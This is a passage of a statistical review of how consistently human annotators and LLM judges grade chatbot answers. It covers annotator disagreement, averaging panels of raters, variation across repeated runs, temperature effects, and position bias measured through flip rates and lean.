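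Reliability also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. In the first section's example, a variance of 4 between answers and an error variance of 1 gave a reliability of 0.80. If the evaluator keeps only good answers, with a variance of 0.25, the same raters have a reliability of 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. The VERA-MH clinicians graded about 31 percent of cases as best practice, 34 percent as suboptimal and 24 percent as potentially harmful, while the psychiatrists' scores bunched near the top of the scale, with the most lenient averaging 4.19 out of 5. As chatbots improve and their answers become more alike in quality, agreement coefficients can fall even if raters are just as careful.

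### Why annotators prefer different answers

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree about ordinary chatbot answers. They counted a pair of answers as divisive if annotators preferred different ones, unless everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. About 39 percent of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref were divisive, as were 24 percent of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

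The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 divisive pairs in each set, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160 percent.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
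| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

When a prompt is underspecified, two very different answers can both be reasonable. For example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who disagree about which is better may each be judging correctly, given how they read the request.

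Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste explains most disagreements and annotator error few, but their table doesn't quite show that. Its "errors" are mistakes in the chatbot's answer, which one annotator may miss or take less seriously than another. It has no row for annotators who misread the question or clicked carelessly. Two answers also nearly always differ in length, so a researcher who looks afterwards for a reason for the disagreement will often find one. The three coders who assigned the causes agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

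### Noise or different standards?

If each answer has one true quality and annotators measure it with error, a dissenting vote is probably a mistake, and evaluators can collect more votes and use the average or the majority. Jafari et al. and Zhang et al. object that annotators often hold different but defensible standards, and that aggregating their votes erases these differences.

Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer short answers and 40 percent prefer long ones, and that one chatbot always writes the shorter answer. A randomly chosen annotator will prefer that chatbot 60 percent of the time. A majority of three annotators will prefer it 65 percent of the time, a majority of nine 73 percent, and a majority of a very large panel almost always. The win rate rises with the size of the panel although nobody's preference has changed. This convergence would be welcome if the votes were noisy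 measurements of one true quality, but here it hides the 40 percent of users who prefer long answers. Reporting the average share of votes instead would keep the figure at 60 percent.

Having annotators grade the same output twice can help separate mistakes from differences in standards. An annotator who made a mistake will often give a different grade the second time, while one with a different standard will tend to repeat the grade. The drug-research study included five repeated questions to measure this consistency.

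Nakamura and colleagues found that the texts that divided their three students also tended to divide the 13 models and the crowd workers. One student's lapse of attention would not make the models disagree about the same text, so carelessness can't be the main cause. But a text that is hard to classify could divide everyone even if it has one correct label, so this is only indirect evidence of ambiguity. The experiment with clearer rules is better evidence, because agreement rose when the instructions changed.

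The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had different standards on boundaries. The strict psychiatrist, who gave 92 percent of responses a score of 2, named a specific requirement and was surprised that so few responses met it, which makes careless reading a less likely explanation. Jafari and colleagues also interpret this psychiatrist's scores for potential harm, the highest of the three, as part of a coherent outlook. That argument is weaker, because their paper describes the scale in two incompatible ways. The methods section says 5 is the best score on every factor, but the results section treats a high harm score as a sign of greater danger. If 5 is the best score, the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries saw the least harm.

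### When more than one label is defensible

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what happens when a rater finds several labels reasonable but has to choose one. They call such rating tasks indeterminate. If the question is whether a comment is toxic, and setting aside slips of attention,

share of "yes" votes = share who find only "yes" reasonable + (share who find both reasonable × chance that they pick "yes")

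A 50 percent yes vote could come from half the raters firmly saying yes and half firmly saying no, or from every rater finding both answers reasonable and picking at random. The votes are identical in both cases, so the evaluator has to ask a different question to tell them apart. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, and they call the ticked answers a response set.

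Treating debatable items as if they had one right answer can change which model judge looks best. Suppose 60 of 100 comments have a clear label and 40 could reasonably go either way. Raters who have to choose mark all 40 as not toxic, perhaps because they give the writer the benefit of the doubt. One judge labels all 60 clear comments correctly but marks the 40 debatable ones as toxic, so it agrees with the raters 60 percent of the time. Another labels only 45 of the clear comments correctly but marks the 40 debatable ones as not toxic, so it agrees 85 percent of the time. A standard validation would choose the second judge, even though it mislabels 15 clear comments and the first mislabels none.

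Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, using an existing set of rated online comments. The judge they selected with common validation methods performed up to 34 percent worse than the one they selected after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating.

An evaluator who uses response sets to count toxic comments must still decide how many raters have to accept the label "toxic" before a comment counts. Guerdan and colleagues treat that cutoff as a policy choice.

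### What averaging can fix

When disagreement really is random, averaging works well. The Spearman-Brown formula is the ICC for a panel mean, rewritten so that it needs only the reliability r of a single rater:

reliability of the mean = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.25, the average of nine raters has a reliability of 2.25/3, or 0.75. Averaging reduces the error variance from three times the variance between items to one third of it.

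The psychiatrists' figures follow the formula. For all factors combined, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the mean of three. Reaching an ICC of 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists for all factors combined and 42 for the boundaries factor.

But 42 psychiatrists would not settle what counts as a proper boundary. Suppose a third of them require an explicit reminder and give a 2 to responses without one, while the others give those responses a 4. The mean of a large panel will approach 3.33, a score that nobody gave. Spearman-Brown treats the raters as interchangeable draws from one population, so it describes how stable this mean is but can't show whether it is a sensible standard.

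Systematic differences in strictness between raters can also create a false gap between systems. If strict raters give a response 2 and lenient raters give it 4, identical responses from two chatbots will average 3.33 when one-third of the panel is strict and 3.00 when half is. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't remove this gap, but having the same people grade both chatbots does.

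Using the same raters does not help when the chatbots differ on the point in dispute. If a new version adds the reminder, the strict psychiatrists raise their score from 2 to 4 and the others stay at 4. The average improvement is 0.67 points with this panel and 1 point with a panel that is half strict. Reporting the two groups separately is then more informative than any average.

### How a judge can agree with doctors better than doctors do

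In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 27 doctors rate chatbot replies from simulated conversations on a scale from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). A model judge's scores for the same replies correlated at 0.49 with an individual doctor's ratings, while two doctors' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41.

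This is possible because a comparison between two doctors includes both doctors' errors. Suppose each doctor's score is a view the doctors share plus that doctor's own random error. If two doctors' scores have a correlation of r, each doctor's score has a correlation of √r with the shared view, which here is √0.41, or 0.64. A judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would reach only 0.64 against a single doctor. A judge whose correlation with a doctor is between 0.41 and 0.64 agrees with that doctor better than a second doctor would, but still reproduces the shared view imperfectly.

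The standard correction for unreliability estimates how closely the judge follows the shared view:

0.49 / √0.41 = about 0.77

The correction assumes that doctors are equally noisy, that their errors are independent of each other and of the judge's, and that both correlations describe similar replies. The 0.49 comes from 488 ratings of 375 replies, but only 104 of those replies had ratings from two or more doctors. If these 104 were independent pairs, the 95 percent interval around 0.41 would run from about 0.24 to 0.56. The corrected figure would then range from 0.66 to just above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The formula is meant for ordinary correlations, but Weilnhammer and colleagues used rank correlations. They also sampled replies from every level of the judge's scores, and that wide spread probably makes both correlations higher than they would be in everyday conversations.

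Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. If its correlation of 0.77 with the doctors' shared view is right, the judge predicts that view better than one doctor can. But the mean of two doctors would correlate with the shared view at 0.76 and the mean of three at 0.82, so a panel of three would do better than the judge.

The doctors' shared view may also be wrong. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Any misconception the whole group held would count as part of the shared view, and a judge with the same misconception would score better for it. A correlation also would not reveal a judge that overrated the safety of every reply by the same amount.

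The same arithmetic limits how well any judge can correlate with noisy labels. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with them is only √0.25, or 0.50. If each score is the mean of nine such raters, the limit rises to √0.75, or 0.87. A judge's correlation with human scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how reliable those scores are and how many raters contributed to each one.

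Measuring a judge's agreement with a consensus can make the judge look better than the people it replaces. Bentley and colleagues report an alpha of 0.81 between their main model judge and the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 among individual clinicians. But the consensus combines three clinicians' ratings, so it is less noisy than any one clinician's. When the researchers added the judge to the clinicians as one more rater, alpha was 0.76. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which compared individual raters throughout, reports a kappa of 0.52 between a judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. The similar values suggest that the labels were hard for both people and the model, but two graders can have the same kappa with an expert and still make mistakes on different answers.

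## Does a model judge give the same verdict twice?

Like human graders, model judges do not always give the same answer the same grade twice. When a judge receives an identical prompt again, it usually repeats a clear-cut verdict, but its verdict on a close comparison can change.

### Why identical inputs give different verdicts

The weighted random draw behind each token (a word or part of a word) starts from the scores that the model computes for all possible tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the leading token:

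probability of a token = exp(score / temperature) / sum of exp(score / temperature) over all tokens

Suppose a judge's probabilities at temperature 1 are 60 percent for the verdict "A" and 40 percent for "B". At temperature 0.5 they become 69 and 31 percent, and at 0.2 they become 88 and 12 percent. At temperature zero the model always writes the most probable token instead of sampling, a method known as greedy decoding.

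Most judges write an explanation before the verdict, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference between runs can grow. One explanation may begin with the first answer's thoroughness, and another with an error in that answer. The explanation almost entirely determines the verdict that follows. The verdict can therefore have a probability near 100 percent in both runs even when the two verdicts differ, which makes that probability weak evidence that the verdict is stable.

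Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical output from a commercial service. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the explanation then continues differently.

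In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lists two more possible causes, a change of hardware and the routing in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, and may choose different ones depending on what else is in the batch. Ayyagari measured how often verdicts changed but did not isolate the causes, so all of these remain hypotheses for the judges in that study.

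### Repeated runs with sampling

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each grade the same items three times with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, where the judge marks whether a summary is consistent with its source, Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, the alphas were 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563, in the same order.

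Qwen3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. In the other 38.7 percent, at most one of the three pairs of runs could match. On average, two runs therefore agreed in at most 0.613 + 0.387/3, or about 74 percent, of cases.

The judges were also more consistent on some qualities than on others. On SummEval, where summaries are scored from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges repeated their scores for coherence and factual consistency fairly well, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. Alpha also falls when nearly all the summaries are equally fluent, so the low values don't necessarily mean that the fluency scores changed more.

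In Yagubyan's fifty trials per question, the judges also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, at the default temperature of 1. The ICC for a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes 44.7 percent of the variance in scores to noise within questions, which is more than the 23 to 42 percent the ICCs imply. The higher figure may count as noise real differences between the two answers to a question, or consistent differences between the two judges.

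Yagubyan estimates that a single score has a 95 percent margin of error of plus or minus 1.2 points. The average scores of the two answers differed by much less, only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is lower because the paired answers were so close. The study used only 29 questions and one company's judges, so its figures may not apply to other evaluations.

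A judge from another company gave a similar result. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each at default settings. The ICC was 0.748 for one run (95 percent interval 0.59 to 0.87) and 0.937 for the mean of five, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts (5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937). The paper calls the variation between runs marginal. That is fair for the five-run average, but about a quarter of the variance in a single grade is error.

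### What greedy decoding hides

Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge repeat its verdict, but it also hides when that verdict is close to a coin toss. A judge that would split 51 to 49 between two answers then picks the same one every time, as does a judge that would split 99 to 1. Ten runs sampled at a nonzero temperature would probably reveal the difference.

Greedy decoding can return the verdict that the judge gives less often under sampling. Suppose the judge's explanation can open in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first opening leads to a verdict for A, and the other two lead to a verdict for B. With sampling, B wins 60 percent of the time, but greedy decoding always takes the most probable opening, so A wins every time.

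Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether this matters in practice. They compared the SummaC verdicts with human labels and measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in percent:

| Judge | One sampled run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
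| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The paper concludes that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the losses are only 0.2 to 0.7 points and none exceeds the standard deviation between runs. A majority vote raises accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, which exceeds that standard deviation for all three judges.

Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat the same phrase until it reaches its length limit. Ayyagari suspects this happened in a pilot where about 24 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict. The pilot used the smallest reasoning budget available for the judge, which probably contributed. Requiring replies in a fixed data format almost eliminated the failures.

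### Repeated runs at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 removes more of the variation for some judges than for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared repeated essay scores from 11 judges at temperatures 0.7 and 0. Sampling accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variance between repetitions, depending on the judge, and only one judge was deterministic at 0.

When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one question split evenly. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to how the service runs the model, though position bias may also contribute if the order of the answers still changed between trials.

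Several studies from 2026 reran newer judges. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on stored answers from ten models. One of the tests was Arena-Hard, in which the judge compares each model's answers to 500 user prompts with those from an early version of GPT-4. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges three to five times and made sure the service did not reuse earlier replies. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges scored 15 cases from Thai bar-exam essays three times.

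| Judge at temperature zero | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arena-Hard | Two runs disagree on 4.9% of comparisons | Ayyagari |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Arena-Hard | Two runs disagree on 5.2% | Ayyagari |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Arena-Hard | Two runs disagree on 3.6% | Ayyagari |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Arena-Hard | Two runs disagree on 0.13% | Ayyagari |
| 16 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro | MT-Bench | Mean test-retest reliability 0.943 | Norman and colleagues |
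| The same 16 judges | JudgeBench | Mean test-retest reliability 0.911 | Norman and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Thai bar exam | Alpha 0.998 | *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Thai bar exam | Alpha 0.945 | *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Thai bar exam | Alpha 0.877 | *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* |

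These judges are much more consistent than those in *Rating Roulette*, and their remaining variation is concentrated in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave differing verdicts across the ten runs on about 12 percent of its Arena-Hard comparisons. On those comparisons, two randomly chosen runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time, a rate between those of an 8–2 split and a 7–3 split.

The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 may understate how often its verdicts change. In Ayyagari's pilot, where it compared answers from two Gemini models, its runs disagreed on 2.9 percent of comparisons, more than 20 times the earlier rate. The pilot used a different prompt and only 80 questions, and the answers in each pair may have been closer in quality than in pairs that include an answer from an early GPT-4. Ayyagari also did not prevent the service from returning stored replies, so the true disagreement rates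 may be higher for all four judges.

Changed verdicts do not always change a ranking, because many of them cancel out. If two runs disagree on 5 percent of 500 comparisons, a model's win rate typically moves by about one percentage point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. With the less consistent Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in roughly half of all pairs of runs.

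Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so their figures don't cover those judges with reasoning on, as people often use them. Small differences between runs can grow more over a long reasoning trace, but the reasoning may also lead more runs to the same correct answer. The bar-exam figures come from only 15 cases, too few to rank the three judges with confidence.

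*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which studies how judges check whether documents are current, used even newer judges. After the form of their requests changed, the researchers sent some identical prompts again. The score changed on 7 of 1,152 items for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for Gemma 4. That is about 1 percent or less, but the rate is higher if only some of the items were repeated. The service did not disclose the temperature it used for the first three judges.

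Small variations in a judge's scores matter more when the systems under test have similar scores. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the German public sector that ranks 39 language models. Its usual judge, GPT-4o mini, graded 200 instances per task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95 percent intervals for the mean score were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. The 39 models' summarization scores run from 0.46 to 0.78, an average gap of about 0.008 between neighbours. A rerun could therefore swap neighbouring models but would be very unlikely to swap the top and bottom of the ranking. The effect on the published summarization ranking is probably smaller, since that score also includes metrics that need no model judge.

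Dalerci and colleagues recommend treating the ranking as a set of broad tiers. They also found that scores for the same output varied two to four times as much among three judges as between runs of one judge.

### How much does a majority vote help?

If an evaluator runs the judge several times and takes the most common verdict, occasional departures from the judge's usual verdict matter less. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each run gives the usual one with probability p, independently of the other runs. For an odd number of runs n, the majority matches the usual verdict with probability

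sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With p = 0.7 and three runs, this is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | More than 0.99 |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps least when the judge is closely split. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all fifty trials 86.6 percent of the time on average, and it took a vote of 11 runs to reach 95 percent. Three runs would have been enough if every question had been equally unstable. But only about 3 percent of verdicts differed from the majority on 14 questions, compared with about 24 percent on the other 15, which needed 15 runs to reach even 90 percent. When a judge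 splits almost evenly, the fifty-trial majority itself depends largely on chance. Yagubyan suggests running every question five to ten times, then adding runs only where the verdicts are divided.

Taking a majority vote over more runs brings the result closer to the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Suppose the usual verdict is correct on 80 of 100 items and wrong on 20, and each run returns the usual verdict with probability 0.7. A single run is then correct 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent of the time. A majority of three raises accuracy to 67 percent and a majority of eleven to 75 percent, but no number of runs can raise it above 80 percent. On the 20 items where the usual verdict is wrong, voting lowers accuracy from 30 percent with one run to 8 percent with eleven.

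### Consistent judges can be wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested this with two small models run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared its average score with the average from nine human annotators.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
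| Correlation with human scores (95% interval) | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Average absolute error in points (95% interval) | 27.71 (25.67 to 29.89) | 18.64 (16.96 to 20.45) |
| Average overrating in points | 23.04 | 9.54 |

LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score on repeated runs more often, but its scores were further from the human ones. The difference in average error is clear, but the correlations are too uncertain to separate the judges. The more consistent judge can therefore be the less accurate one, though two judges aren't enough to show that accuracy generally falls as consistency rises. More runs would hardly help LLaMA-3-8B, because its repeated scores for a response had an average standard deviation of only 0.28 points, while it overrated responses by 23 points.

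Changing the temperature is unlikely to remove this kind of bias either. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, each judge's average severity changed by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale between temperatures 0 and 0.7. A repeatable verdict can also depend on something other than quality. Qwen 3 8B, for example, had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges that Norman and colleagues reran, but also the strongest position bias.

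## How do the order and length of answers change a verdict?

Swapping the order of two answers reveals the position bias of a judge such as Qwen 3 8B. A language model reads a prompt as one sequence, so the swapped pair is a new input, although a fair judge would still pick the same answer. The effect of length is harder to study than the effect of order because a longer answer may be better.

### Flip rate and lean

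The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the answers swap places. The lean shows how strongly a judge favors one slot:

lean = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, never declares a tie, and changes its verdict on 20 pairs when the order is swapped. If it picks whichever answer comes first on all 20, the first position wins 120 of the 200 verdicts, and the lean is 0.10 (the share above one half). If it picks whichever comes first on 10 of those pairs and whichever comes second on the other 10, the lean is zero. The flip rate is 20 percent in both cases.

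Pairs without a flip give each slot one win, so only flips can create a lean:

lean = |share of pairs where the first slot wins twice − share where the second slot wins twice| / 2

Without ties, the lean therefore can't exceed half the flip rate.

### Indecision or order-following?

A judge may flip because it can't decide. Suppose it has a preferred answer and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. It flips when it picks the preferred answer once and the other answer once:

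flip rate from indecision = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 18 percent when p is 0.9 and peaks at 50 percent when p is 0.5. The rate for a mix of easy and hard pairs can't exceed 50 percent either, because it is an average of the rates for the individual pairs.

Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q. It flips whenever it picks the same slot twice:

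flip rate from order-following = q² + (1 − q)²

This is never below 50 percent. It is 82 percent when q is 0.9 and 100 percent when the judge always picks the first answer.

Both formulas come from *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). Models from four open-weight families judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Overall, the verdict flipped with the order for 55.4 percent of pairs, which is more than indecision alone can produce. The rate was 78.8 percent for Gemma 2, 53.4 percent for Yi 1.5, 47.3 percent for Llama 3.1 and 42.1 percent for Qwen 2.5. If Gemma 2 ignored content entirely, its flip rate would mean it picked the answer shown first about 88 percent of the time.

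Awuni and colleagues point out that a flip rate below 50 percent, as for Llama and Qwen, can't by itself separate indecision from a mild position bias. The lean, which is the first slot's share of verdicts minus one half, can help separate them. An undecided judge is as likely to pick the first slot twice as the second slot twice, so its flips cancel out. But the first answer won 77.8 percent of the panel's verdicts, and that lean of 0.278 is almost exactly half the flip rate, so nearly all the flips must have favored the first slot, including those of Llama and Qwen.

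The lean also casts doubt on the order-following formula for Yi. A flip rate of 53.4 percent gives a q of about 0.63, which would mean Yi picked the second slot both times on 14 percent of pairs. Hardly any judge did that. More plausibly, each judge followed the content on some pairs and picked the first answer on the rest.

A judge that always declares a tie never flips, so a low flip rate isn't always a good sign. Awuni and colleagues excluded a fifth judge, Falcon 40B, partly because it declared a tie 88.5 percent of the time.

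### Twenty-one judges

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges made by nine providers. They measured leans on MT-Bench. For 17 of the judges, they also measured flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. The table shows 11 of those 17. Retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs.

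| Judge | Lean, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Retest reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.916 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
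| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 0.917 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest lean of all 21, at 0.002, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second largest. Minimax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen 3 8B but had a small lean, so its flips went both ways.

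Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had high retest reliability and a large position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would show the same combination, so the two are not contradictory, though Norman and colleagues call this a consistency–bias paradox.

The average flip rate rose from 9.9 percent on MT-Bench to 17.3 percent on JudgeBench. In the detailed results, it rose for 13 of the 17 judges, and by a factor of at least 1.5 for 10 of them (the main text counts 7 of 16). Every flip on JudgeBench includes a wrong verdict, because only one of the two verdicts can be right, so GPT-4o-mini's flip rate of 38 percent means at least 19 percent of its verdicts were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, whose flip rate more than tripled, ranked fifth among the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 flipped less often on JudgeBench's harder items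 than on MT-Bench, and held the top two places on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues had predicted leans below 0.05 for three models with built-in reasoning, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction. This is weak evidence about whether reasoning reduces position bias, because the team had turned the models' reasoning off or limited it.

The leans are also hard to reconcile with the flip rates. Without ties, no lean can exceed half the flip rate, but 9 of the 17 published leans do. Qwen 3 8B's lean of 0.192 exceeds even its full flip rate of 0.189. The published leans may be doubled because they were calculated as the first answer's share of wins minus the second's. Or ties may have been counted as verdicts that the first answer didn't win, which would give even a fair judge a lean. The true leans could be half as large as published, or smaller still if ties are responsible, but the flip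 rates don't have this problem.

### Why does Claude Haiku 4.5 look mild in one study and extreme in another?

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a modest lean in the table above, but *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger one when the model compared summaries of news articles. The model picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first summary in both orders on only one. If it judged all 1,000 pairs in the data set, its lean was about 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.5.

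The summaries may have been closer in quality than the MT-Bench answers, leaving more room for order to matter, but that can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the same summaries with the same prompt and picked the same slot twice on only 106 pairs, so many of the pairs had a difference that a judge could recognise.

The prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues told the judge to reply with a single letter, so it gave its verdict without first writing an explanation. Norman and colleagues recorded free-form reasoning with each verdict. Comparing the answers in writing may weaken a judge's tendency to choose one slot. GPT-4o-mini's results are consistent with this, with a lean of about 0.12 on the summaries and 0.047 on MT-Bench. But the two studies differ in both task and prompt, so it is unclear which caused the difference in lean.

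The summary experiment also cannot separate a preference for the second slot from a preference for the letter B, because the second summary was always labeled B. A fault in the program that read the replies could also produce a long run of Bs. Running Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same summaries with and without an explanation, and with the letters swapped, would narrow down the cause. Until someone does this, a bias measured with one prompt on one task is a poor guide to the same judge's bias with other prompts or tasks.

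The test can also make position bias look too small. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and allowed them to declare a tie. Their position bias scores were at most 0.04, and Soumik concludes that the bias is now negligible. But a judge can easily notice that two texts are the same and still let the order decide when two different answers are close in quality. One of the five judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the second-largest lean in the study by Norman and colleagues.

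### What the remedies do to a close win rate

Suppose an evaluator compares systems X and Y on 100 prompts. The judge picks X in either order on 30 prompts, picks Y in either order on 20, and takes whichever answer comes first on the other 50. X is slightly ahead on the prompts where content decides. The win rate depends on how the evaluator handles order:

| Procedure | Judge calls | Win rate of X |
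|---|---|---|
| X always first | 100 | 80% |
| X always second | 100 | 30% |
| Random order for each prompt | 100 | 55% on average |
| Both orders, every verdict counts | 200 | 55% |
| Both orders, flips count as ties worth half a win | 200 | 55% |
| Both orders, flips dropped | 200 | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry model with an order term | 200 | 57% |

A fixed order is the worst choice because it gives one system all the benefit of the judge's position bias. For example, the usual program for loading RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge that always chose the first answer would get everything right, so Norman and colleagues randomized the order.

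Randomizing the order of the answers requires no extra judgments and favors neither system on average, but it adds noise. On the 50 prompts where the judge chooses by position, a coin toss effectively decides the winner. The standard error of the win rate is 5.0 percentage points with a random order and 3.5 when the judge sees both orders.

Doubling the number of prompts also costs 200 calls, however, and it reduces the error of the random-order design to 3.5 points as well. For two closely matched systems, the variance that each prompt contributes is

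one verdict in random order: about 1/4

average over both orders: about (1 − flip rate)/4

Instead of grading each pair of answers in both orders, an evaluator can use the same number of calls to grade twice as many prompts, each in one random order. Doubling the prompts halves the variance, so grading both orders is more precise only if the flip rate exceeds 50 percent. At a flip rate of 10 percent, near the MT-Bench average, grading both orders gives a standard error about a third larger. This assumes that more prompts and answers are available at little cost. Only grading both orders shows which pairs flip, but doing so for a sample of pairs is enough to estimate the flip rate.

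Counting flips as ties, worth half a win each, gives the same 55 percent as averaging the verdicts. Flips pull the result towards 50 percent:

win rate = 0.5 + (1 − flip rate) × (win rate on consistent pairs − 0.5)

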